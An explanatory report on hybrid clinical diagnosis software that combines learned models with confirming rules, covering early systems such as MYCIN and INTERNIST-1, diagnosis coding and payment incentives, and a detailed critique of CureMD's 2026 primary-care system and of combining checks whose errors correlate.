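# Rule-Based Confirmation and Learned Suggestion in Clinical Diagnosis, and the Risks of Assigning Diagnosis Codes Automatically

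## What do the rules, the learned model and the diagnosis code each do?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient at the time of a decision. The simplest kind warns of a drug allergy. Diagnostic programs name diseases the patient may have, and researchers have built them since the early 1970s in two main ways. In the first, people write medical knowledge as if-then statements, which together make up a rule base. In the second, a fitting procedure uses past patient records to set the numbers inside a program, which is called a learned model. A hybrid system uses both to reach one result. Often the learned model suggests diseases and the rule base confirms them. Some systems then write a diagnosis code into the patient's record, and in the United States that code also goes on the bill.

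### One patient, from blood test to bill

A hypothetical 68-year-old woman who feels well sees her family doctor for a yearly check-up. A routine blood panel shows a fasting glucose of 133 milligrams per decilitre, above the American Diabetes Association's diagnostic threshold of 126 for diabetes. Diabetes is still only suspected, because the association's guideline calls for a second abnormal result in a person without symptoms. A laboratory can make a mistake, and a patient can forget that she had breakfast.

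The doctor orders a second test, HbA1c, which reflects average blood glucose over the previous two or three months. The result is 6.8%, above the threshold of 6.5%, so the doctor now treats the diagnosis as established. In this report, "confirmation" means that step, whether a person or a program takes it.

Neither test shows which type of diabetes she has. Her age, her weight and the slow onset point to type 2, and the doctor writes that in the note. A coder or a coding program turns the note into E11.9, the code for type 2 diabetes without complications. The practice sends E11.9 to the insurer with a separate code for the visit itself. The visit code sets most of the price, and the diagnosis code gives the reason for the visit.

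Software could be used at any of these points. A learned model might have suggested diabetes as a possibility a year earlier, based on her weight and older results. A rule base could compare the two results with their thresholds, and a coding program could enter E11.9 automatically. An error at one point can carry over to the next. For example, if she had eaten before the first test, a rule that assumes fasting would still accept the result.

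### A rule and a learned model for the same disease

The rule for this patient confirms diabetes if fasting glucose is at least 126 and HbA1c is at least 6.5%. Anyone can read it and check it against the guideline, and the same two numbers always give the same answer. The rule would not confirm diabetes at an HbA1c of 6.4%, even though that is just below the threshold. It also cannot be applied to a patient who never had the tests.

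A small learned model works differently. The simplest learned model for diagnosis in *Learning from the experts* (Ravuri, Kannan and colleagues, 2018) is logistic regression. It gives every finding a weight for every disease, adds up the weights of the findings a patient has, and converts the total into a probability. For one disease, the probability is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s is the total.

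In an example with invented weights, the starting value for diabetes is −4.0, a slightly raised glucose last year adds 1.6, obesity adds 0.9 and a parent with diabetes adds 0.7. A patient with none of these findings has a total of s = −4.0 and a probability of about 2%. A patient with all three has s = −0.8 and a probability of about 31%, which is far too low to establish diabetes but high enough to justify a blood test. When the model covers many diseases, it computes a total for each and converts the totals into shares that add up to 100%. Sorting the diseases by share gives a ranked list of suggestions.

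A program fits the model's weights by comparing its probabilities with the recorded answers for thousands of past patients and adjusting the weights in small steps until the two agree better. The recorded answer is the training label, and in models built from health records it is usually a diagnosis code. The model is therefore fitted to what doctors and coders wrote down, which can differ from what the patients had. For example, a patient with unnoticed diabetes is recorded in the training data as not having diabetes.

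### How much a positive result is worth

Three measures describe how well a test performs, and they apply equally to a blood test, a rule and a learned model with a cut-off. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, and this is the one a doctor needs when a flag appears on the screen. It depends on how common the disease is among the people tested:

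PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Here is a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, used on 10,000 people in two settings.

| | Disease in 2% of people | Disease in 20% of people |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 2,000 |
| Of these, flagged | 180 | 1,800 |
| People without the disease | 9,800 | 8,000 |
| Of these, flagged wrongly | 490 | 400 |
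| Positive predictive value | 180 of 670, about 27% | 1,800 of 2,200, about 82% |

Both columns describe the same test. In a mostly healthy population, most of its flags are wrong because the 5% of healthy people it flags by mistake outnumber the 90% of sick people it flags correctly. If a developer reports only sensitivity and specificity, a family doctor therefore can't tell how often a flag is right.

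The arithmetic is also why confirmation is a separate step. If the 670 flagged people in the first column take a second test of the same quality, it flags 162 of the 180 who are ill and about 25 of the 490 who are not, and the positive predictive value rises to about 87%. That holds only if the second test's mistakes are independent of the first's. If a repeated test goes wrong for the same reason each time, most of the gain disappears.

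### The early programs and what they cost

Both approaches are about half a century old. The forerunner of the learned model was a program for diagnosing sudden abdominal pain, written in Leeds by the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and colleagues. It applied Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to data on how often each symptom occurred with each disease. In 1971 the team ran it on 304 emergency patients without showing the output to the surgeons treating them. The program's top diagnosis matched the final one in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior clinician who saw the patient. In eight of its 25 failures, the program could not have given the correct diagnosis because the patient's condition was not on its short list of diseases.

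The program spread to other hospitals. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, compared doctors' performance before and after the computer was introduced at eight centres, with over 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested the program on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. It was right in 48 to 59% of them and an amended version in 56 to 62%, while clinicians were right in 65%. Sutton concluded that programs of this kind had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. One likely reason for the gap between Leeds and Scotland is that probabilities collected in one place reflect that place's mix of patients and habits of examination, a problem that learned models still have.

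MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise on serious infections, is the classic rule base. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives Rule 036 in English: if an organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is bacteroides. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 for strength of belief, so MYCIN's rules mostly raised or lowered the certainty of a conclusion, whereas a guideline threshold gives a yes or no. MYCIN eventually had about 500 rules. A doctor could ask why the program needed a piece of information and see the rule it was using.

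MYCIN performed well. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) had eight outside specialists rate prescriptions for ten difficult meningitis cases without knowing that one prescriber was a computer. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty. The study covered only ten cases, and the specialists judged treatment, not diagnosis.

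Even so, nobody tried MYCIN on the wards. *Major Lessons from This Work*, a retrospective by its builders, records that they retired the infection knowledge base in 1978. A consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, some about data already stored on other computers in the same building. The builders also came to see gathering knowledge as "the critical bottleneck". Although a programmer could in principle add or delete one rule without touching the others, in practice rules overlapped, so the same evidence could count twice. Physicians had to spot many of the overlaps themselves, and the team eventually made one person responsible for keeping the knowledge base consistent.

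INTERNIST-1, developed at the University of Pittsburgh, was designed to cover all of internal medicine. Its builders wrote a profile for each disease and gave every finding in it an "evoking strength" and a "frequency". Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, likens evoking strength to positive predictive value and frequency to sensitivity. Fever in alcoholic hepatitis has an evoking strength of 0 and a frequency of 4 out of 5, because most patients with the disease have a fever but a fever alone is very weak evidence of it. The frequencies came from published case reports, and the evoking strengths came mainly from the judgement of senior clinicians.

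The program confirmed a leading diagnosis once no competitor remained or the diagnosis scored at least 90 points above the nearest one, whatever its absolute score. It could not withdraw a confirmed diagnosis when later evidence contradicted it. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports a test of the program on 19 hard published cases containing 43 major diagnoses. The program got 25 right, the hospital's clinicians 28 and the expert discussants 35. The researchers had reviewed 42 cases and kept only those whose diseases were all in the knowledge base, which somewhat inflated the program's results. They still judged it too unreliable for clinical use.

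By then the knowledge base had taken 15 person-years, and by 2010, by Miller's account, it had taken about 50. To profile one disease, a contributor read 50 to 250 articles, which took two to four weeks full-time. The known findings for a typical disease changed slowly, by 1 to 3% a year, while the best treatments change within a few years. When the computer scientists wanted a richer model that could represent time and severity, the senior physician, Jack Myers, replied that he had already given the project ten years and did not have another hundred. Miller and Myers kept the existing profiles and built Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a personal-computer program. A full INTERNIST-1 consultation took a doctor 60 to 90 minutes, but with QMR a doctor could look up or compare diseases in seconds to a few minutes.

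Learning from records is appealing because a new batch can update a model without weeks of reading for each disease. Ravuri and colleagues tried to preserve some of the earlier work by using a descendant of INTERNIST-1 to generate a million simulated cases and training models on them. Today's rule bases for confirming conditions such as diabetes are much narrower than MYCIN. They mostly hold laboratory thresholds, and the laboratory's computer supplies the results automatically, but someone still has to update the rules when the guideline changes.

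### What the code is, and how it changes payment

ICD-10-CM is the United States version of the international classification of diseases. According to the CDC, the federal public health agency, the World Health Organization, which owns the parent classification, authorised the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) to develop the American one. The code set changes every year. The 2027 edition added 190 codes and removed 30, for a total of 74,879, according to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*. NCHS writes the accompanying rules with the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the public insurance for people over 65. Their *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026) cover the choice of codes and whose statement can establish a diagnosis. CMS passes each update to the contractors who process Medicare claims, most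 recently in *October 2026 (2027 File) Update of the International Classification of Diseases* (2026), effective 1 October 2026.

A diagnosis code identifies a category of disease but includes none of the evidence for the diagnosis. E11 is type 2 diabetes, E11.9 is type 2 diabetes without complications, and E11.22 is type 2 diabetes with diabetic kidney disease. The claim contains only the code, while the glucose of 133 and the HbA1c of 6.8% stay in the record, where an auditor can look for them.

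Codes can raise payment in two ways. In hospital, insurers mostly pay a set amount for each stay according to its diagnosis-related group, a category that depends on the main reason for admission and what the hospital did. Many groups come in tiers, and a secondary diagnosis, meaning any condition recorded besides the main one, can move the stay into a higher-paying tier. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of D62, the code for anaemia after acute blood loss. Adding D62 to a delivery otherwise recorded as uncomplicated can move it into a group that pays more. The higher payment is meant to cover the extra care that complications need, but the hospital receives it whether or not the woman had that care. The brief comes from the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers, who pay such bills, and links a recent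 rise in these codes to AI tools, mainly based on timing.

The second way is through Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people who would otherwise be in the government's own Medicare plan. CMS pays the insurer a monthly base amount for each member, multiplied by a risk score calculated from the member's age, sex and previous year's diagnosis codes. This is meant to keep insurers from losing money on sick people and therefore avoiding them. If the base payment is $1,000 a month and a diabetes code adds 0.15 to the score (again, invented figures), E11.9 for the 68-year-old woman is worth $150 a month to her insurer, or $1,800 over the following year, even if she sees the doctor only once. The code has to appear again each year for the payment to continue. In the government's own plan, the same code would have added almost nothing to the price of her visit.

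## How does one hybrid system divide the work, and how well does it do it?

In March 2026, researchers at CureMD, a New York company that sells electronic record systems to medical practices, published a hybrid system for primary care. A learned model takes a patient's routine blood results and lists the most likely diseases, the doctor orders further tests, and a rule base confirms a disease when the new results meet the criteria for that disease. The researchers built the system from the records of 593,055 patients at 547 primary care centres in the United States. They tested the model on stored records and report no trial with doctors or patients.

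CureMD already sells a similar product. Its undated brochure *Transforming Healthcare with Explainable AI* lists "Likely Diagnosis with Labs", which uses clinical notes as well as laboratory results. Another CureMD brochure, *The Healthcare Operating System*, reports that the company has 40,000 active providers and 55 million patient records.

### What a confirming rule contains

A panel of physicians extracted the rules from clinical guidelines. The rule base covers 59 health conditions, and a single rule can confirm one or more of them. Each rule consists of several requirements that must all hold, and each requirement has four parts: a laboratory test, a type of comparison, a value and a unit. In this format, the diabetes rule described earlier would have two requirements:

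| Laboratory test | Comparison | Value | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fasting glucose | at least | 126 | mg/dL |
| HbA1c | at least | 6.5 | % |

The 68-year-old woman meets both, so the program confirms diabetes and assigns a code. If that code is E11, it specifies type 2 diabetes, but her tests do not show the type.

The unit is included because some laboratories report glucose in millimoles per litre. Her result of 133 would then appear as 7.4, and a program that compared 7.4 with 126 would not flag it. When CureMD's researchers prepared the patient records, they mapped the different names for each test to a single name and ignored values with inconsistent units. Clinical experts then verified the mappings.

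The format is easy to read but narrow. All the requirements must hold, so a guideline that accepts either of two combinations of results needs two rules. None of the four parts records the patient's sex, the date of the test or whether the patient had fasted. The World Health Organization's threshold for anaemia is 12 grams of haemoglobin per decilitre in women and 13 in men, so the program must handle sex somewhere else, and the researchers do not explain where. Guidelines also differ on whether meeting a threshold is enough to confirm a disease.

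The program compares the latest results with the stored rules and assigns ICD-10 codes, a process the researchers call "fully automated". They describe no step at which a doctor approves the code. CureMD's AI scribe, a separate product that turns a recorded consultation into a clinical note, does come with a promise that nothing enters the record without a physician's approval.

### How the model arrives at a suggestion

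Patients often do not yet have the results that a rule needs, and the learned model is for them. Its inputs are age, sex and one year of laboratory results, including the blood count and the metabolic, lipid and liver panels. For a patient with a disease, the researchers used the year before the first recorded diagnosis. The model's twelve output classes are eleven disease groups, which together contain 37 ICD-10 codes, and "normal". "Normal" means only that a patient has none of the 37 codes, so the class can include people with cancer or high blood pressure.

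The researchers used XGBoost (Chen and Guestrin, 2016), a program that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. A tree for diabetes might first split patients by whether their glucose is above 110, then split the higher group by age. Each patient ends up at one of the tree's end points, which raises or lowers the patient's total for diabetes by a set amount. The program then fits another tree to reduce the remaining error, and repeats this many times. Finally, it converts the totals for the twelve classes into shares that add up to 100%, as logistic regression does. Unlike logistic regression, trees can represent a threshold and give the same result more weight in one kind of patient than in another.

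XGBoost also handles missing data. Each branching point has a default direction for patients who lack the value it tests. To choose that direction, the program tries sending all of these patients left, then all of them right, and keeps whichever reduces the error more. CureMD's researchers could therefore leave missing results blank.

The absence of a test can therefore change the prediction. Doctors order tests for diseases they suspect, so a model can gain accuracy from which tests a patient has had, whatever the results were. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which, for most common laboratory tests, the presence and timing of an order predicted three-year survival independently of the result. It also proves that when the decision to order depends on the level the test would measure, a single set of records cannot show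 how much of a prediction comes from the value and how much from the order.

That matters for a system meant to help with patients whose disease nobody has suspected yet. If some of the model's accuracy comes from doctors' suspicions, it will do worse on those patients than its test results indicate. CureMD's use of common panels probably reduces the problem, since doctors order them for all sorts of reasons. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which the model uses only 39 routinely measured substances and a second model first fills in the missing measurements, so that the diagnostic model cannot use patterns in which tests doctors ordered.

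Two steps in preparing the data raise smaller doubts. The records run from 2000 to 2023, and the researchers took normal patients' results from their latest year, while patients with a disease could have been diagnosed at any time in the period. Normal patients' tests are therefore probably more recent on average, and the model could use changes in laboratory practice to recognise them. The researchers also removed outliers, identified by standard deviation, as reporting errors, but some extreme values are real results from very sick patients.

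### Giving rare diseases more weight

The data contain 102,802 patients with upper respiratory infections and 15,346 with white-cell disorders. A model trained to maximize overall accuracy tends to perform poorly on the smaller group. The researchers first balanced the classes by discarding patients until every class was the size of the smallest. With twelve classes, that would leave about 184,000 of the 593,055 patients. The model performed worse after this change.

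They then kept all the patients and weighted each class by the inverse of its frequency, so an error on a patient with a white-cell disorder counted 6.7 times as much as an error on a patient with a respiratory infection. Using the square root of these weights, which lowers the ratio to about 2.6, worked best. They chose the square root by trial and offer no theory for why it worked best.

With weights, a well-fitted model's output for each disease is proportional to the disease's true probability multiplied by its weight, so the list may no longer be in order of likelihood. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of a respiratory infection and a 15% chance of a white-cell disorder. If the white-cell disorder has a relative weight of 2.6, its 15 becomes 39, and it ranks above the infection. A doctor may prefer that order if the rarer disease is more serious.

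For the same reason, a share of 40% does not mean a 40% chance. In *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) describe class weighting as seemingly incompatible with calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, and offer a way to recover the probabilities afterwards. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested resampling, a related practice, on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. The methods they tested included discarding patients, which CureMD tried first. Resampling did not improve the ranking of patients by risk, and it generally made the predicted probabilities less accurate. CureMD's researchers report no measure of calibration.

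### Explanations and follow-up tests

Beside the list, the doctor can see which results influenced it. The system uses SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and divides the distance between that average and one patient's prediction among the patient's findings:

prediction = average prediction + contribution of finding 1 + contribution of finding 2 + …

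The calculation is short for a model that only adds up weights. In the invented logistic regression for diabetes, obesity added 0.9 to the total. If 40% of patients are obese, obesity adds 0.36 to the average patient's total. Its contribution is therefore 0.9 − 0.36 = 0.54 for an obese patient and −0.36 for a patient who is not obese. In a model made of trees, the effect of one finding depends on the others, so SHAP averages its effect over every order in which the findings could be added. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one division of the credit satisfies three conditions. Two of these are that the parts add up to the prediction and that a finding's credit cannot fall if the model changes so that the finding counts for more.

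SHAP is mathematically guaranteed to divide a model's output fairly among its inputs, but that division may have little to do with the patient's body. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a feature with a high SHAP value may be a proxy for something unmeasured rather than a cause. In CureMD's model, even a test that nobody ordered can receive a SHAP value, because the default directions use the missing result. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) warns that a doctor who sees the SHAP value for one patient's age may assume it would be about the same for similar patients of that age, but it may differ when age interacts with other findings.

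CureMD's researchers used average SHAP values to check the trends the model had learned, and they provide individual SHAP values to explain each prediction. They expect this to win physicians' trust, but they did not test whether it helps physicians notice a wrong suggestion.

The system also recommends tests that could confirm a suggested disease. The researchers grouped the 37 codes partly by the tests physicians order to confirm them, so each group has its own set of tests. They do not report which tests or how many the system recommended, or how often those tests confirmed a disease.

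### How often the recorded diagnosis is on the list

The researchers set aside 20% of the patients for testing, keeping the class proportions the same. They measured top-N accuracy, which is how often the recorded diagnosis is among the model's N highest-ranked suggestions. Accuracy was 31.18% for the first suggestion alone, 66.43% for the first three and 83.10% for the first five. The researchers chose a list of five because accuracy passes 80% at that length, but they give no clinical reason for the 80% threshold.

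A score of 83% is easier to reach when there are only twelve classes and some are much larger than others. A useful comparison is a fixed list of the five most common classes, given to every patient without using a model. The paper's table of patient numbers is enough to calculate that list's score. The five largest classes are respiratory infections (102,802), lipid disorders (77,558), normal (72,643), vitamin D deficiency (69,122) and anaemia (60,784). Together they contain 382,909 of the 593,055 patients, so the fixed list would include the correct class for about 64.6% of patients.

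| Length of list | CureMD's model | Fixed list of the commonest classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.18% | 17.3% |
| 2 | 52.65% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 66.43% | 42.7% |
| 4 | 76.00% | 54.3% |
| 5 | 83.10% | 64.6% |
| 6 | 88.43% | 73.0% |
| 7 | 92.43% | 81.3% |

The model is better at every list length, and with five entries it roughly halves the misses, from 35.4% to 16.9%. But the fixed list also passes the researchers' 80% mark, with seven entries instead of five. The paper doesn't include this baseline, so a reader could easily credit the model with the whole 83%.

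The fixed list never includes kidney disease, diabetes or any of the other smaller groups. The overall score doesn't show this weakness, but the paper's recall figures do. Recall, or sensitivity, is here the share of patients with a given recorded diagnosis whose list includes that diagnosis.

| Class | Patients | Recall, first place | Recall, top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper respiratory infections | 102,802 | 0.332 | 0.943 |
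| Normal | 72,643 | 0.495 | 0.916 |
| Lipid disorders | 77,558 | 0.303 | 0.866 |
| Anaemia | 60,784 | 0.429 | 0.860 |
| Lung diseases | 49,121 | 0.124 | 0.827 |
| Vitamin D deficiency | 69,122 | 0.310 | 0.823 |
| Kidney diseases | 25,553 | 0.359 | 0.815 |
| Reflux and related stomach disease | 50,086 | 0.235 | 0.802 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 30,403 | 0.202 | 0.685 |
| White-cell disorders | 15,346 | 0.297 | 0.674 |
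| Hypothyroidism | 24,084 | 0.171 | 0.528 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 15,553 | 0.126 | 0.488 |

Weighting these recalls by class size reproduces the overall 31.2% and 83.1%, so the paper's two sets of results are consistent. The model's advantage over the fixed list comes from the seven groups the list omits, which make up 35% of patients. For these groups, the model's five suggestions include the recorded diagnosis about 73% of the time. For the five most common classes, they include it about 89% of the time, while the fixed list always does because it consists of those classes.

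The model does poorly on the diseases at the bottom of the table. Its five suggestions include ischaemic heart disease, which covers angina and heart attacks, for 49% of the patients later diagnosed with it, while five classes drawn at random from the twelve would include it 42% of the time. The figure for hypothyroidism, an underactive thyroid, is 53%. Thyroid-stimulating hormone, the usual test for hypothyroidism, is in none of the four panels the researchers name, and doctors diagnose heart disease mainly from symptoms, heart tracings and imaging. The model does better with diabetes, at 69%, but still left it off the list for three in ten patients who went on to receive that diagnosis, although the metabolic panel includes glucose.

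Top-N accuracy also does not count the wrong suggestions in a list of five. Each patient has one recorded class, so at least four of the five are wrong by the paper's own standard. For a normal patient, at least four are diseases. A doctor who followed up every suggestion would order many unnecessary tests, but the first suggestion alone matches the record less than a third of the time. The researchers expect the system to reduce unnecessary testing, but they did not count tests.

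Normal patients, who have none of these diagnoses, make up only 12% of the data but probably a larger share of an ordinary practice. More of the suggested diseases would be wrong there, for the same reason that positive predictive value falls when a disease is rarer.

### How the result compares with earlier models

CureMD's researchers took the top-N measure from *Development of machine learning model for diagnostic disease prediction* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2021), which used 86 laboratory tests, age and sex to distinguish 39 diseases in 5,145 cases. The first suggestion from its combination of three models was correct 65% of the time, and the first five included the correct disease 93% of the time. Five random guesses would include it only about 13% of the time, so this is a much stronger result than CureMD's.

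The mix of diseases probably explains much of the difference. Park and colleagues chose diseases common among emergency patients, such as heart attacks, hepatitis and pancreatitis, many of which change the blood sharply. Some of their best scores also rest on very few test cases, such as three for malaria. *An application of machine learning to haematological diagnosis* (Gunčar, Kukar and colleagues, 2018) covered diseases of the blood itself, where blood tests should be most informative. Its model reached 59% with one suggestion and 88% with five. With only the tests hospitals usually run on admission, it still reached 57% and 86%, which supports CureMD's premise that routine panels contain a lot of diagnostic information, at least for some diseases.

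Park and colleagues also gave the same laboratory data to five specialists in internal medicine, who were right 20% of the time when they gave one diagnosis and 47% when they gave five. Doctors rarely diagnose from laboratory results without meeting the patient, so this comparison does not show that the model is a better diagnostician. CureMD's paper has no comparison with doctors.

### One diagnosis per patient

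The twelve class sizes add up to exactly 593,055, so the researchers gave each patient one class. Patients in primary care often have several of these diseases at once. The 68-year-old woman could easily have diabetes, a lipid disorder and early kidney disease, and the researchers do not explain which would become her recorded class. Because the model's shares must add up to 100%, evidence for one disease also lowers the shares of the others.

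This can make the model look worse than it is. The anaemia group includes D63, the code for anaemia caused by a chronic disease, and kidney disease is a common cause. If a patient has both conditions but the recorded class is anaemia, the scoring counts an error when the model ranks kidney disease first. The cancer study avoids this by estimating a separate probability for each diagnosis within the next 730 days, so a patient can have a high probability for several. CureMD's system could do the same, but its top-N figures would then need a new definition.

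### What blood tests cannot confirm

The plan is that the model suggests a disease, the doctor orders the tests and a rule confirms the diagnosis. But the rule compares blood results with thresholds, and doctors diagnose several of the eleven groups in other ways. They diagnose a cold or a sinus infection from symptoms and an examination, and a sore throat sometimes with a swab. They diagnose reflux from symptoms or by looking into the oesophagus with a camera, and asthma and chronic obstructive lung disease with breathing tests. The rule cannot confirm these diagnoses, even when the model has suggested them correctly. Respiratory infections, reflux and lung diseases together account for 202,009 patients, or 34% of the data.

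The model often classified respiratory infections as lower lung disease. The researchers consider this error reasonable because the two groups have similar symptoms, but the model had no information about symptoms. The error more likely occurred because neither group leaves a distinctive pattern in routine blood results.

The researchers acknowledge that relying on laboratory data is a limitation, and they list vital signs, social history and symptoms as missing. *MedClarify* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much each kind of information helps diagnosis. Its researchers hid one category at a time from a language model that was diagnosing published and examination-style cases. Accuracy fell most without laboratory findings, by 19.8 percentage points, but it also fell by 16.6 points without imaging, 7.2 without symptoms and 7.1 without the physical examination. The proportions would probably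 differ in primary care, where many patients have minor complaints, such as a sore throat, and no imaging.

### The confirming half has no results

All of these figures concern the suggesting model. The paper reports no sensitivity, specificity or positive predictive value for the rules, which confirm diagnoses and assign the codes. It also does not list the 59 health conditions, print a complete rule or report how many patients met one. Readers cannot tell how many of the eleven disease groups the rules cover.

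The missing figures matter more than any detail of the model, because a wrong confirmation puts a disease in the patient's record, while a wrong suggestion leads only to a test or a moment's thought. The researchers could have made a first check by running the rules on their 593,055 patients and counting how often each rule agreed with the recorded diagnosis. A disagreement would not always mean that the rule was wrong. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) found that in its British cohort, 19% of people with diabetes-range results, 32% with kidney-disease-range results and 62% with anaemia-range results had no record of the condition. But a doctor could have reviewed a sample of the disagreements, and a rule that confirmed a disease in far more patients than expected would have stood out.

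### Two apparent slips in the paper

According to the paper, 15.68% of the test patients had a respiratory infection and the model predicted 17.33%. These two figures are almost certainly swapped, because the share in the full dataset is 17.33% (102,802 out of 593,055) and the test set was supposed to keep the same proportions. If so, the model predicts too few respiratory infections, not too many.

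The correction is small, but the researchers use this comparison as evidence that the model identifies the right disease groups, and comparing totals cannot show that. The test set has about 118,600 patients, of whom about 20,600 had a respiratory infection. The model put that class first for about 18,600 patients, but at a recall of 0.332, only about 6,800 of those (37%) were correct. The totals nearly match because the number of patients wrongly included is close to the number wrongly left out. The same can happen with a table that converts diagnoses into codes. If a practice expects 500 diabetes codes a year and the software produces 500, someone still has to check that they belong to the right patients.

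The other discrepancy is in the paper's table of diseases, which lists E55 as dyslipidaemia (abnormal blood fats) and E78 as vitamin D deficiency. ICD-10 has them the other way round. HCC Buddy's *FY2027 ICD-10-CM reference*, a page on a private coding site, lists E78 as disorders of lipoprotein metabolism and other lipidemias, and datalabs.health's *ICD-10 Code Detailed Page* lists E55 as vitamin D deficiency.

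The swap may be only a typing error in the table. If it is also in the program that built the classes, patients with abnormal blood fats trained the class called vitamin D deficiency. The accuracy figures would be the same, because they do not depend on class names, but the doctor would read the wrong disease and order the wrong test. If the rule base uses the same table, a patient with high cholesterol could end up with vitamin D deficiency in the record and on the bill. The published figures do not show which of these happened. SHAP could help identify a swap in the classes, since cholesterol results should dominate the explanations for whichever class contains the lipid patients.

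Simple checks would miss this kind of error. Both codes exist, so software that only rejects invalid codes accepts them, and the patient numbers still add up. E78 is a heading, and a bill needs one of the longer codes beneath it, so a program that adds the extra digits could carry the mistake into a code that looks complete. Finding the error requires comparing each name in the local table with the official description of its code, or running a patient with a known answer through the software. For example, an LDL cholesterol of 190 should never produce a code that begins with E55.

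## Do the two halves check each other or share the same mistakes?

In CureMD's system, the learned model and the rule base work one after the other, so neither half checks the other's answer. Other hybrid systems run both halves on the same patient and compare the answers. How many mistakes the comparison catches depends on what the system does when the halves disagree and whether they tend to make mistakes on the same patients.

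### Five ways to combine rules and a learned model

Ng (2024), in *Enhancing Medical Learning and Reasoning Systems*, describes five arrangements of rules and learned models, taken from Kierner and colleagues' review of work published between 1992 and 2022. In one, a learned model processes the data and rules then draw the conclusion. CureMD's system roughly follows this order, with a doctor between the two steps. Rules can also come first, cleaning or filtering the data before the model uses them. CureMD does a little of this when it ignores laboratory values in inconsistent units.

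Some developers build the rules into the model itself. One neural network for diagnosing pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, incorporates the PIOPED criteria, a published standard for reading lung scans. Rules can also supply the cases a model learns from, as in the 2018 system by Ravuri and colleagues.

In the remaining arrangement, the rules and the model run in parallel, and a further step combines their answers by requiring both to agree, accepting a flag from either, or taking a weighted average. Only this arrangement produces two answers to compare, and Kierner and colleagues found little published work on it in clinical settings.

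### What a second check is worth

Suppose two checks each have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and their errors are independent, meaning a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. If the system flags a patient only when both checks do, it flags 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of sick people and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of healthy people. If a flag from either check is enough, it flags 99% of sick people and 19% of healthy people.

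If the two checks err on exactly the same patients, the second adds nothing. Requiring agreement then gives 90% sensitivity and 10% false positives, the same as one check alone. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. If each check wrongly flags a share f of healthy people, and r is the correlation between their flags among those people, the chance that both flag the same healthy person is:

f² + r × f × (1 − f)

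With f = 0.1, the result is 1% when r is 0, 5.5% when r is 0.5, and 10% when r is 1. The table applies these rates to 10,000 people, 2% of whom have the disease, and assumes the same r for sick people.

| Condition for a flag | Sick people flagged (of 200) | Healthy people flagged (of 9,800) | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 180 | 980 | 16% |
| Both must flag, independent errors | 162 | 98 | 62% |
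| Both must flag, r = 0.5 | 171 | 539 | 24% |
| Both must flag, identical errors | 180 | 980 | 16% |
| Either may flag, independent errors | 198 | 1,862 | 10% |

Even a moderate correlation between the two checks' errors removes most of the benefit of using both. Developers can't calculate this correlation from each check's sensitivity and specificity, so they have to run both checks on the same patients and count the errors they share.

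### An ADHD service that requires agreement

Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) has no blood test. At a National Health Service trust in South West Yorkshire, diagnosing adults involves questionnaires, a structured interview called DIVA and a full psychiatric history. Specially trained senior clinicians conduct the interview, and there are too few of them. *A hybrid AI approach for supporting clinical diagnosis* (Tachmazidis, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a system meant to settle the clear cases and leave the rest to specialists.

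The rules came from three interviews with one specialist in adult ADHD. The program applies them in order. If the DIVA scores are below a threshold, the answer is "no". Otherwise, if the questionnaires point to several other problems, such as anxiety, heavy drinking or a personality disorder, the answer is "expert", because these can cause symptoms similar to those of ADHD. High DIVA scores lead to "yes" only if neither of these rules applies. The learned half is a decision tree, which always outputs "yes" or "no".

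| Learned tree | Rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Expert |
| Yes | Expert | Expert |
| No | Yes | Expert |
| No | No | No |
| No | Expert | Expert |

The first test covered 69 patients. On their own, the rules gave a definite answer for 38 and were right for 35. When the rules and the tree had to agree, the system answered for 35 and was right for 32. The tree had made the same three mistakes as the rules, so requiring agreement removed none of them, and the three extra patients sent to an expert were ones the rules had classified correctly. The researchers expected the two halves to catch more of each other's errors with more patients.

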